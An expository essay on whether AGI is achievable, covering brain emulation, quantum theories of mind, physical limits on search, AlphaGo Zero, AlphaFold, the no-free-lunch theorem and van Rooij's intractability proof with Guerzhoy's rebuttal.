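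No one has a complete map of a mouse brain. In April 2025 the MICrONS collaboration published the most detailed data so far on part of one, about a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The researchers recorded the activity of some 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched films. They then sliced the tissue and used electron-microscope images to trace more than 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. This gave them both the wiring and the activity of the same cells.

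Wang and colleagues built the predictive model that accompanied the data without using the wiring. They trained an artificial network on about 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice to predict each neuron's activity from the film, the animal's eye and pupil movements, and its running speed. With a little data from a new mouse, the network could predict how that animal's neurons would respond to new films. It also did well on moving dots and noise patterns, which look very different from the natural films it was trained on. The researchers could also predict a cell's type from what the network had learned about its responses.

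A model trained on samples of activity from a living visual cortex predicted the cortex's responses to new kinds of input. The visual cortex is a complex system by any of the seven criteria, so this result is evidence against the claim that samples from a complex system never represent it. The success is partial. Neurons respond differently each time they receive the same stimulus, and the model captures only part of this variation. It also covers only one function, in animals whose heads were held still, and does not include planning, long-term memory or the decision to look away.

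The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli and colleagues, revisited the questions that Sandberg and Bostrom had covered in 2008. Mapping has become much cheaper. By the report's estimate, the cost of tracing a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Recording neural activity has progressed more slowly, and no one has yet recorded every neuron of a behaving animal fast enough to detect individual spikes. For small brains, Zanichelli and colleagues consider data a tighter constraint than computing power.

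These experiments don't settle how much detail a full emulation needs, which probably depends on the behaviour being copied. Copying a reflex may take little more than a wiring diagram. Hunger, mood and learning involve slow chemical signals and changing synapses, which present models mostly leave out. All of these details are still at or above the level of cells and the chemicals that pass between them.

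### Quantum states in microtubules

Some theorists believe that the relevant level is far lower. The physicist Roger Penrose reached this view through mathematics. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent and sufficiently rich set of rules for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, so their understanding cannot come from following rules, and no computer can have it. The usual objection is that we can see this only if we know that the rules are consistent. People make mistakes, and nobody can check whether the rules a brain follows, whatever they are, are consistent.

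If thinking is not computation, the brain must use some physical process that computers cannot reproduce. Penrose proposed one that physicists have never observed. In quantum mechanics a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two states at once. Penrose suggested that gravity makes a superposition collapse into one of the states after a time of about

τ ≈ ħ/E

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is an energy that grows with the masses involved and with how far apart the two states place them. The outcome, he thought, is something that no program could calculate.

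The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that the collapse happens in microtubules. These are hollow tubes of a protein called tubulin, about 25 nanometres across, that help cells keep their shape and move materials around. Penrose and Hameroff proposed that tubulin molecules enter superpositions together, and that each joint collapse is a moment of conscious experience. If a collapse occurs every 25 milliseconds, to match a well-known brain rhythm, E is about 4 × 10^-33 joules. Hameroff has estimated that the microtubules in one neuron perform about 10^16 operations a second, which would put the whole brain at 10^27, far above any of Carlsmith's estimates.

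The superposition would have to survive those 25 milliseconds in a warm, wet cell. Contact with the surroundings destroys superpositions, a process called decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that this would take about 10^-20 seconds for a neuron that is both firing and not firing, and about 10^-13 seconds for a microtubule. The neuron's time is so short because its two states place around a million ions on different sides of the cell membrane, and every collision with a nearby molecule leaves a trace of which side they are on. Signals in the brain take from a thousandth to a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer than either superposition would last.

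Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model. He had assumed that the two states lie 24 nanometres apart, while their theory requires a separation about the size of an atomic nucleus. With this and other corrections, they calculated a time of 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds, but even the longer time is 250 times too short. To reach the required time, they had to assume that ordered water and a gel around the microtubules shield them, and nobody has shown that living neurons have this shielding.

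The experimental evidence for Penrose and Hameroff's theory is mixed. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that rats given a drug that stabilizes microtubules took about 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. This suggests that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia, but it would also fit an explanation without quantum effects, since microtubules have many ordinary functions in neurons. The simplest version of the theory's collapse process predicts that matter should give off faint radiation. Physicists looked for this radiation in a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy and didn't find it. In 2022 Derakhshani and colleagues concluded that the theory is highly implausible if it relies on that version, though more elaborate versions remain possible.

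Tryptophan, a building block of tubulin and many other proteins, absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. In 2024 the physicist Philip Kurian and his colleagues reported that assembled microtubules re-emit a larger share than loose tubulin does. They attribute this to superradiance, in which many molecules emit light together, faster than each would alone. The result is evidence that a collective quantum effect can occur in a protein structure at room temperature.

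In 2025 Kurian used this result to estimate the computational capacity of living matter. He relied on a theorem that a system with energy E can pass through at most 4E/h distinguishable states a second, where h is the Planck constant. A single ultraviolet photon with a wavelength of 280 nanometres carries about 7 × 10^-19 joules, which allows roughly 4 × 10^15 changes a second. From such calculations he concluded that life on Earth has performed far more operations in its history than one would estimate by counting neuron firings.

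Like the Bekenstein bound, this limit doesn't measure what a system does. It is the same for a photon in a microtubule as for one in a drop of sunscreen. To matter for thought, the light would have to affect which signals neurons send to one another, and no experiment has shown that it does. The only light inside the skull is also very faint, and comes from cell chemistry.

None of this rules out quantum effects in the brain. If Kurian were right, copying the brain would take more computation but would still be possible, and engineers are already building quantum computers. Only Penrose's version, which relies on uncomputable physics, would put thinking beyond every computer, and even that wouldn't rule out an artificial device that used the same physics. Ordinary computers already play Go, translate and prove theorems. The tasks they learn to do as well as people evidently don't require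 whatever microtubules may contribute.

### Why a failed copy need not matter

Even if every attempt at emulation failed, because of peptides, turbulence or some process in the microtubules, AGI would be impossible only if Landgrebe and Smith were also right that emulation is the only way to get there. Rapaport compares their argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because the only way up is a ladder and no ladder is long enough. He also quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who remarked that we can fly even though we still don't understand feathers.

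"Emulation" can mean copying a particular person's mind or building a system with human-level intelligence. Simon points out that forecasters may be unable to predict where a particular hurricane will come ashore and still be able to build a model that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, a program might fail to reproduce what one person would say next Tuesday and still have human-level intelligence. That failure matters a great deal to someone who hopes to survive death by having their mind uploaded, but much less to someone who wants a machine that can do an accountant's job.

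Landgrebe and Smith think no shortcut exists because a useful machine has to act in a world full of complex systems, including weather, markets and other people, and they believe it would need adequate models of those too. Simon replies that if coping with a hurricane means predicting it accurately, people can't cope either, and if it means boarding up the windows and leaving town when the forecast is bad, rough models are enough. Landgrebe and Smith answer that their book doesn't make this argument about coping, and that people cope because they evolved to. But in giving that explanation, they concede that a system can cope with the world without an accurate mathematical model of it.

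Evolution is also a counterexample to the idea that producing a mind requires being able to predict it, because evolution produced minds with no model of anything. The philosopher David Chalmers made a related argument, that if evolution could create intelligence, so can people. Landgrebe and Smith object that nobody knows how to recreate evolutionary pressure, and that evolution is more complex than the intelligence it produced. Their objection is fair against rerunning natural selection, but it doesn't apply to training artificial networks, where engineers specify a task and a method of improvement and let the network's behaviour emerge. Wang and colleagues, for example, had no theory of how the mouse's visual cortex works when they began to train their model of it.

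The successes so far don't prove that a functional equivalent exists for everything people do. Planning over months, or learning an unfamiliar trade from a few examples, might need something that only brains have. To prove that, someone would have to identify the ability and show why no other mechanism can supply it. Neither the failure to simulate a worm nor the seven properties of complex systems does this. If an equivalent does exist, engineers must still find it among an enormous number of possible programs.

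## Finding answers in spaces too large to search

A one-gigabyte program is a string of 8 × 10^9 bits, so there are 2^(8 × 10^9) possible programs of that length. If engineers had to try them one by one to find a program that does everything people do, AGI would be out of reach, because physics limits how many programs any machine can try.

### The most that any machine could try

An early estimate of that limit came from the mathematician Hans Bremermann. A machine can act on information only if something physical represents it, reasoned Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, and he took the energy level of some part of the machine as his example. Two levels that differ by ΔE take some time Δt to tell apart, and by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle

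ΔE × Δt ≥ h

where h is the Planck constant. The machine cannot use more energy than its mass contains, which is mc². It gets the most from that energy by dividing it into portions of size ΔE, each of which represents one bit. That makes mc²/ΔE bits, and replacing ΔE with h/Δt gives mc²/h bits a second. For one gram, mc² is 9 × 10^13 joules and h is 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, so the rate is 1.4 × 10^47 bits a second. Bremermann rounded it up to 2 × 10^47.

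He then imagined a computer as heavy as the Earth (6 × 10^27 grams) that had been running for as long as the Earth has existed, which he put at up to 10^10 years, or 3 × 10^17 seconds. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 4 × 10^92 bits, and he stated the limit as about 10^93. If checking an arrangement takes at least one bit of processing, this computer could check every setting of at most about 309 two-way switches, since 2^309 is about 10^93.

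Bremermann called his limit a conjecture and admitted that the argument had gaps. They hardly matter here, because each extra switch doubles the work. If the true limit were four times higher, the computer could handle two more switches. If it had the mass of all the ordinary matter in the observable universe, it could handle about 94 more. (Bremermann's own example of an impossible search had 300 two-way variables. By his figures the Earth-sized computer would finish it in about 50 million years.)

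The blog post *Transcomputational Problems* notes that Bremermann was thinking about problems with too many possibilities to search almost a decade before computer scientists posed their best-known question, P versus NP. That question asks whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve. Bremermann pointed out that a mosaic of 100 × 100 black and white cells has about 10^3,000 patterns, and that chess has about 10^120 possible sequences of moves. He concluded that speed alone would not overcome the difficulties of recognizing patterns and proving theorems. He was right about speed, but computers now sort photographs and play chess very well without going through every possibility.

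### Counting Go positions without listing them

The number of possible positions in the board game Go is far above Bremermann's line. Two players place black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points, each trying to surround more territory. Each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white, so there are 3^361 possible arrangements. An arrangement is legal only if every connected group of stones touches an empty point. Tromp calculates in *The Number of Legal Go Positions* that about 1.2 per cent of the arrangements, or about 2 × 10^170, are legal.

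That number is exact, although nobody could have listed the positions. In the 1990s Go enthusiasts wrote programs that tested every arrangement on small boards. A 5 × 5 board would have taken one of these programs about a week, and a 6 × 6 board more than 10,000 times as long. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) describes a better method, in which a program fills the board one point at a time. The legal ways to complete a partly filled board depend only on the colours of the 19 points along the edge of the filled part, which stones there still need an empty neighbour, and which of those stones are connected. Partly filled boards that match in these respects can be completed in the same ways, so the program groups them into one class and stores only their number. It never needs more than about 363 billion classes. Updating all of them at each of the 361 points takes about 10^14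 steps, compared with 10^172 for testing every arrangement.

In 1983 the computer scientist J. M. Robson proved that, in the worst case, the time needed to play Go perfectly grows exponentially with the size of the board. But a program can beat every human without playing perfectly.

### How AlphaGo Zero chooses a move

DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes its main component, a neural network that takes a position as input and produces two outputs. One is a probability P for each possible move, a first guess at how good the move is. The other is a value, an estimate of who will win.

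Before it moves, the program looks ahead by running 1,600 simulations, each with three stages:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows the most promising move, then the most promising reply, and so on. "Most promising" means having the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions it has already looked at beyond that move, and U is proportional to P/(1 + N), where N is how often it has tried the move.
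2. When it reaches a position it has not yet examined, it runs the network once to get the probabilities and value there.
3. It adds the new value to the averages for all the moves that led to the position.

The formula for U focuses the search on moves with a high P but still lets the program explore others. A move with P = 0.4 starts with a large bonus, which falls to a quarter of its initial size after three tries, so the program tries other moves too. A move with P = 0.001 has almost no bonus, so the program rarely tries it. After the simulations, the program favours the move it has tried most often.

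The move chosen after 1,600 simulations is usually much better than the network's first guess, so the network can learn from it. The program plays against itself, and training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search results and its values closer to the actual outcomes of the games. The next searches start from better guesses and so produce better moves to learn from.

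AlphaGo Zero began with random play. In three days it played 4.9 million games, then beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. If an average game lasted 200 moves, it examined at most

4.9 × 10^6 × 200 × 1,600 ≈ 1.6 × 10^12

positions in training. That is about 10^-158 of the legal ones.

This works because positions resemble one another. What the network learns about a group of stones in one corner applies to the same group in other corners, and to the vast number of positions that differ only on the far side of the board. The ratings of a larger version, trained for 40 days, show how much of its strength came from the network's knowledge and how much from search. It was rated 3,055 when it played the network's first choice without looking ahead, just below the 3,144 of the program that had beaten the European champion in 2015. With search, it was rated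 5,185. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning three games out of four.

Training is also a search, and it bears more directly on whether engineers can find a program for AGI. A network like AlphaGo Zero's has more than 20 million adjustable weights. Even if each weight had only two possible values, there would be about 10^(6,000,000) possible networks. After 700,000 steps, training had produced one that played Go at a superhuman level. At each step, gradient descent calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, so a single step provides millions of pieces of information about how to change the network.

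Hints can mislead a search. In an example from Bremermann, two switches score 1/2 when both are off, 0 when only one is on, and 1 when both are on. Anyone who starts with both off and changes one switch at a time will get stuck at 1/2, because either change lowers the score. With n switches, you may have to change half of them at once, and the number of ways to do that is again close to 2^n. In Bremermann's experiments, step-by-step improvement often got stuck like this, even on problems with a handful of variables.

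Go programs have weaknesses too. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program built on much the same principles. The new program won more than 97 per cent of its games by drawing KataGo into a circular formation whose danger KataGo failed to detect. Human players could learn to do the same. Guided search had produced a program that played extremely well in the positions that normally come up, but it had not solved Go.

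### Levinthal's paradox

Some physical processes also find answers in enormous spaces. A protein is a chain of units called amino acids, and most proteins have to fold into a particular shape to do their job. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out how strange this is. A chain of 100 units has 99 links, and each link has two angles that can turn. If each angle has three stable settings, the chain has 3^198 arrangements, or about 3 × 10^94, which is beyond Bremermann's line. A chain that tried 10^13 arrangements a second would need about 10^74 years to try them all, yet real proteins often fold in a few thousandths of a second.

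Levinthal inferred that proteins don't search at random. In 1992 Robert Zwanzig, Attila Szabo and Biman Bagchi calculated how little guidance they need. In their model, each link is slightly biased toward its correct setting because the wrong ones have a little more energy. They found that a difference of a few kT, where kT is roughly the energy of random jostling at temperature T, is enough to bring the folding time down to a realistic length.

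Applying the same idea to Levinthal's 198 angles shows why. Without any preference, each angle is right one time in three, and all of them are right at once one time in 3^198. If a wrong setting costs an energy U, it becomes less common by a factor of e^(-U/kT), and the fraction of arrangements that are completely right is

1 / (1 + 2e^(-U/kT))^198

For U = 2kT, this is one in 4 × 10^20, and at 10^13 tries a second the chain would need about a year. For U = 3kT, it is one in 150 million, and the time falls to 15 millionths of a second. These times are rough, since each arrangement grows out of the last. A typical hydrogen bond takes several times kT to break, so a preference of this size is physically reasonable.

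The space is just as large, but the chain no longer has to get every angle right at once by luck, because each angle tends to settle by itself. In the same way, anyone could set a panel of 300 switches in a few minutes if each switch clicked when it was in the right position.

Real folding is more complicated than the model. Units far apart on the chain attract each other, some proteins get stuck in wrong shapes, and cells have other proteins that help them fold. Computer scientists have also proved that finding the lowest-energy fold is intractable in the worst case, even in very simplified models. But cells don't contain worst cases, because natural selection has preserved chains that fold reliably, while most random chains have no stable fold.

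### What AlphaFold does instead of searching

For fifty years biologists could not reliably predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, even though proteins fold quickly. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most of the single proteins in a blind test, with a typical error of about the width of an atom.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without simulating folding or trying out shapes. It starts by looking up related proteins in other species. If a mutation at one position tends to come with a mutation at another, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, because the second mutation restores a fit that the first one spoiled. The network estimates the relation between every pair of amino acids, which for a chain of 100 means only 4,950 pairs. It revises these estimates until they are consistent. For instance, if A is close to B and B is close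 to C, A cannot be far from C. It then converts the estimates into positions in space and feeds these back in for another round. The network learned to do this from well over 100,000 laboratory-measured structures. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins combine with DNA, drugs and other molecules. It starts with the atoms in random positions and corrects them in steps.

By 2025, predicting the basic fold of a single protein was largely solved. Large assemblies, RNA and how antibodies bind their targets remained much harder to predict. Proteins that switch between two shapes are also hard to predict. Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues reported in 2024 that AlphaFold predicted both shapes for only one of seven such proteins outside its training data.

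In 2025, Matthew Masters and colleagues tested whether such programs had learned the physics of how drugs bind. They changed the units of a protein that hold a molecule in the protein's pocket, so that the molecule should no longer fit. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs often put it there anyway. In another study that year, Peter Škrinjar and colleagues found that the programs' accuracy fell sharply for combinations of protein and molecule unlike those in the training data. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, claimed to have more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on such hard cases, but it did not disclose the method.

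These failures fit the way AlphaFold works. It uses patterns from decades of laboratory measurements and from the evolutionary record in place of an impossible search, and it does worst where both kinds of data are scarce. AlphaFold shows how a machine can find answers in a space too large to search, but it is a poor model for a near-omniscient machine, which would have to find them without such evidence.

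### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem seems to show that such successes must be offset by worse results on other problems. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready, who gave the theorem its name, proved that all search methods that never try the same option twice do equally well on average across all possible problems.

An example with four closed boxes shows why. Each box contains a 0 or a 1, and the searcher wants to find a 1. There are 16 ways to fill the boxes. If the first box contains a 1, eight ways are left, and the second box contains a 1 in four of them. The same is true if the first box contains a 0. The opened boxes give no clue about the closed ones, so no order of opening the boxes is better than any other. Culberson, in *On the Futility of Blind Search*, derives results of this kind by imagining an adversary who can, in effect, wait until the searcher opens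 a box before deciding what is in it.

The theorem covers only blind search, in which the only information available is the scores of the options already tried. A program that can read the rules of a game or the layout of a maze has more information than that, so the theorem does not cover it. Culberson therefore argues that the theorem restricts search methods much less than the standard conjectures of computer science do, since those apply even to a program that is given a full description of the problem.

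The average also includes problems that nobody could ever meet. There are 2^(2^300) possible rules that assign yes or no to each setting of 300 switches. A typical one has no pattern, so stating it means listing every answer, which takes 2^300 bits. Fewer than 2^(10^10) of these rules can be stated in a gigabyte. Every problem that people have ever posed about 300 switches comes from this tiny fraction, and the theorem doesn't establish how search methods compare within it.

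The theorem can still hold for a smaller collection of problems. In 2001 Chris Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley showed that it holds for any collection that stays the same when the scores are shuffled among the options, and for no others. Go fails that test, because randomly shuffling the values of its positions would produce something that is no longer Go, and what AlphaGo Zero knows about corners would be useless in it.

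### Why real problems have so much structure

*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) gives the best-known explanation of why the problems people care about are among the easy few. Its example is a program that tells cats from dogs in pictures of a million pixels. If each pixel has one of 256 shades of grey, there are 256^1,000,000 possible pictures, and an arbitrary rule for labelling them would need a separate entry for each. Yet networks with a few million weights, or even thousands, do such jobs well.

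Lin and colleagues think this is possible because the laws of physics are simple in ways that networks can exploit. They illustrate it with a microphone that measures air pressure at n successive moments. Suppose that someone wants a formula for how probable any given recording is. With n = 1,000, the simplifications work like this:

| What the formula assumes | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | infinitely many |
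| Readings affect each other only in pairs | 501,501 |
| Only neighbouring readings affect each other | 2,000 |
| The same rule holds at every moment | 3 |

The first assumption reflects the basic equations of physics, which rarely multiply more than four quantities together. The second is locality, meaning that things directly affect only what is next to them, and the third is symmetry. The world is also built in levels, from atoms to molecules to cells to animals, and each level depends mainly on the one below. A network with many layers can work back through these levels one at a time.

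None of these properties is guaranteed. Lin and colleagues point out that simple data can become very complicated if some relevant quantities are not observed. They also expect drawings, text and music to be more complex than simple physical systems, but far closer to natural data than to random noise.

Tomaso Poggio, a computer scientist at MIT, has a more general explanation that doesn't depend on physics. Each step of a program uses only a few pieces of information. So anything a computer can calculate efficiently, meaning in a reasonable number of steps, is built from a network of small parts, each with two or three inputs. Poggio and colleagues prove this in *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo et al., 2025) and call the property compositional sparsity.

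*Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) gives an example of how much smaller a network can be when it splits a problem into small steps. To multiply eight numbers, it can multiply them in pairs, then the four results in pairs, then the last two, for a total of seven multiplications. Lin and colleagues showed that a network needs only four units for each multiplication, so 28 are enough. They also proved that a network with a single layer between input and output needs 2^8, or 256. For 300 numbers, the network that multiplies in pairs needs about 1,200 units, while the single-layer network needs 2^300.

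A rule made of small parts can also take fewer examples to learn. A table of an unknown rule with eight inputs, each with ten settings, needs 10^8 entries. If the rule consists of seven two-input parts, seven tables of 100 entries are enough, provided that the learner knows how the parts fit together and can observe each one. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for networks that see only the inputs and the final output. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs to the individual parts, not with the total number of inputs. The result covers networks with more weights than training examples, as the largest modern ones have, as long as the weights stay small overall.

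But a good network can exist without any practical way to find it. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) criticizes Lin and colleagues' explanation on this point, arguing that the real question is how a network that starts from pixels finds a rule that recognizes dogs. Danhofer and colleagues agree that this is the weak point of their own theory. They note that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some rules built from small parts are practically impossible to learn from examples. They suggest that learning becomes much easier when the data show intermediate steps, as a worked solution in a textbook does. Human writing is full of such steps, which may be partly why language models learn to reason from it.

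Rival explanations are that real data may vary in only a few ways, however many pixels they have, or that only a few combinations of the inputs may matter. Which explanation is right makes little difference to the state-count argument, because each of them gives a reason why the size of a space can be a bad guide to how hard it is to find something there.

### Locks that give no clues

Cipher designers deliberately remove the structure that could make a search easier. The widely used cipher AES scrambles a message with a secret key of at least 128 bits. There are 2^128 possible 128-bit keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. That is far below Bremermann's line, and Go has about 10^132 times as many legal positions. Yet no known method of finding the key does much better than trying the keys in turn. A machine that tested 10^18 keys a second would need about 10^13 years to try them all, nearly 800 times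 the age of the universe.

Like the safe that opens for only one setting of 300 switches, AES gives no sign that a guess is close. Decrypting with a key that has one wrong bit produces gibberish that looks no more like the original message than the gibberish from a key with 60 wrong bits. A search method therefore can't improve its guesses step by step, and a neural network has no pattern to learn. Lin and colleagues write that cryptography aims to make patterns look random, to thwart attempts to find them.

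A cipher can have more keys than another and still be much weaker. In the simplest kind of newspaper cryptogram, each letter stands for another, which gives 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 possible keys, or about 4 × 10^26. That is more than five billion times as many as DES, the American government's standard cipher from the 1970s. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a special machine to try DES keys, and it found the right one in 56 hours. People can solve the newspaper cryptogram by hand in less than an hour, by guessing that the most common symbol is E, looking for THE, and using each letter they get right to help find the next.

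Nobody has proved that AES is as secure as it seems, and someone may yet find a pattern in it. A large quantum computer could in theory search 2^128 keys in about 2^64 steps, although doubling the key length would bring the number of steps back to about 2^128. Exact calculations for many interacting electrons may be another case where the size of the space is a real obstacle. Only a near-omniscient machine would need to solve such problems, since people can't break AES either.

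Mathematics may be the most interesting borderline case. Dean and Naibo (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* that finding proofs is inherently difficult for any machine, because no program can decide for every mathematical statement whether it follows from the accepted axioms. They add that the computer successes they examined were forms of brute-force search. That description is now out of date, because in July 2025 experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and wrote out the proofs in ordinary prose.

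Even the brute-force searches that Dean and Naibo had in mind skipped nearly all the possibilities. One of their examples is a puzzle about colouring the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule and colleagues proved that this can't be done for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. There are about 10^2,355 ways to colour that many numbers, but they used symmetries and some number theory to reduce the cases they had to check to about a trillion.

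## Proofs that learning human behaviour is intractable

Guided search works for Go but fails against a good cipher. Training an AGI on examples of what people do can work only if the task is more like Go. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that it is more like breaking the cipher. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, studies the limits of computation. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, she and her colleagues grant that thinking may be computation and that a program able to do it exists, but they argue that nobody could find that program in a realistic amount of time.

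### Hard problems and reductions

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how fast the work of solving it grows with the size of the input. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that for an input of n bits, the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Otherwise, the problem is intractable. For n = 300, a method that needs n² steps takes 90,000, while one that needs 2^n steps takes about 2 × 10^90.

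The standard example of a hard problem is satisfiability. Given a panel of switches and a list of conditions, such as "switch 4 is up, or switch 9 is down, or switch 20 is up", the problem is to decide whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Checking a proposed setting is quick, but every known method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case.

Satisfiability belongs to NP, the class of problems for which a "yes" answer is quick to check given the right evidence. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give polynomial-time methods for everything in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is called NP-complete. Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems are intractable, but nearly all computer scientists think they are, because decades of work have not produced a fast method for any of them.

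To prove that a new problem is hard, mathematicians usually use a reduction. They show that anyone who could solve the new problem quickly could also solve an old one that they already believe to be hard. Squaring and multiplying give a small example. Since

a × b = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4

a machine that squares numbers can also multiply them. For 7 × 5 it squares 12 and 2, subtracts 4 from 144, and divides by 4 to get 35. If multiplication were intractable, squaring would therefore have to be intractable too. But the reduction needs a machine that can square any number it receives. A machine that squares only the numbers up to 10 could not even multiply 7 by 5, and its existence would tell us nothing about how hard multiplication is.

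### What the engineer has to learn

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. They describe each situation a person might be in as a string of n bits, and each possible behaviour as another string. In every situation, only some behaviours count as human-like. A probability distribution determines how often each pair of situation and behaviour occurs.

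Dr. Ingenia can draw as many of these pairs as she has time for, with no errors in them. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her program must fit in K bits of memory, and she knows that a suitable program of that size exists. She succeeds if her program A satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a situation s drawn at random. On the right, |B| is the number of possible behaviours and |B_s| the number that are human-like in that situation, so |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of blind guessing. The extra term ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If one behaviour in four is human-like, n is 100 and ε is 1/n², a success rate of 25.01 per cent is enough. Her method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance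 of success is also no smaller than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

Strings of n bits can describe 2^n situations, so the number of situations grows very quickly with n. At 160 words a minute and five letters a word, a minute of talk contains about 800 letters. At roughly one bit a letter, there are 2^800, or about 7 × 10^240, different minutes of ordinary English, and adding a second minute squares that number. Bremermann's Earth-sized computer could process only 10^93 bits in the age of the Earth.

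There are too many possible conversations for a program to learn to converse by encountering all of them. Children don't learn that way either, and the number of conversations doesn't determine whether a small sample is enough to learn from. Van Rooij and colleagues need their proof to show that a small sample is not enough.

### How the proof works

The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved to be NP-hard in 2022. The problem involves pairs drawn from a distribution, each made up of a string of n bits and a single bit. The solver must decide which of two cases holds, and is promised that one of them does. Either some efficient program of at most k bits predicts the single bit correctly every time, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

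Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. She treats the strings as situations and the single bits as behaviours, and sets her memory limit K equal to k.
2. She runs the learning method many times and tests each resulting program on fresh pairs.
3. If the best program beats chance by a clear margin, she answers that a perfect program exists. Otherwise she answers that none does.

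When a perfect program exists, her learning method has some chance of finding a program that does better than chance. Even if the method succeeds in only 1 run in 100, the probability that 1,000 runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. When no program of the allowed size does better than chance, the programs her method finds can pass the test only by luck, which is very unlikely if she tests them on enough fresh pairs. She would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly and almost always correctly. Since that problem is NP-hard, she cannot have such a method unless every problem in NP is easier than computer scientists believe.

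The difficulty is in finding the program. Van Rooij and colleagues allow every candidate program to run in polynomial time, so their result holds even if human thinking is easy to compute.

### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude

They conclude that anything engineers build in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, or even one general ability such as language or reasoning. They call existing systems "decoys" that cannot meet even the low standard in the theorem and must be wrong in exponentially many situations. They add that modelling abilities one at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because if the pieces were tractable to build and to join, the whole would be tractable too, which would contradict the theorem.

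The proofs are aimed mainly at the claim that AGI is inevitable. A company that promises to reach AGI by machine learning is claiming that its search for a suitable program will succeed in a realistic time. The objection that the existence of such a program doesn't guarantee this is correct. A short, fast program can produce data from which nobody can recover the program, as AES does whenever someone encrypts a message. But the stronger conclusion, that learning human behaviour is one of these cases, requires a fact about human behaviour.

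### Guerzhoy's objection

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy thinks this fact is missing. His *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) points out that the word "distribution" changes meaning during the argument. Van Rooij and colleagues first use it for the distribution of human situations and behaviours, but in the proof it means any distribution that an efficient process could generate, because Dr. Ingenia has to feed her method whatever pairs an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. A method that learned only human behaviour would be useless for that, just as a machine that squares only small numbers is useless for multiplication.

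The proof therefore shows that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, but not that they all fail on the distribution of human behaviour. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed rules cannot be learned from examples.

Satisfiability is NP-complete in general, but it becomes easy if each condition mentions only two switches. "Switch 4 is up or switch 9 is down" means that if 4 is down, 9 must be down. A program can put one switch down, follow the chain of positions this forces, and check for a contradiction. If it finds one, it tries the switch up instead. If both positions fail, the conditions can't all be met. If one succeeds, the program can keep every position in that chain and never revisit them. A panel of 300 switches takes at most 600 of these trials, although there are 2 × 10^90 ways to set the switches. Calling such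 a panel intractable because satisfiability is NP-complete would be the mistake that Guerzhoy finds in the theorem's application to people.

Conditions on three switches can also be manageable in practice. Heule and colleagues settled the puzzle about colouring numbers red and blue, which is a satisfiability problem of this kind. It has a switch for each number and two conditions for each trio that must not be all one colour. Dean and Naibo argue that finding proofs is inherently difficult, but the worst case again differs from the cases people meet, because their argument covers infinitely many statements that no mathematician will ever care about.

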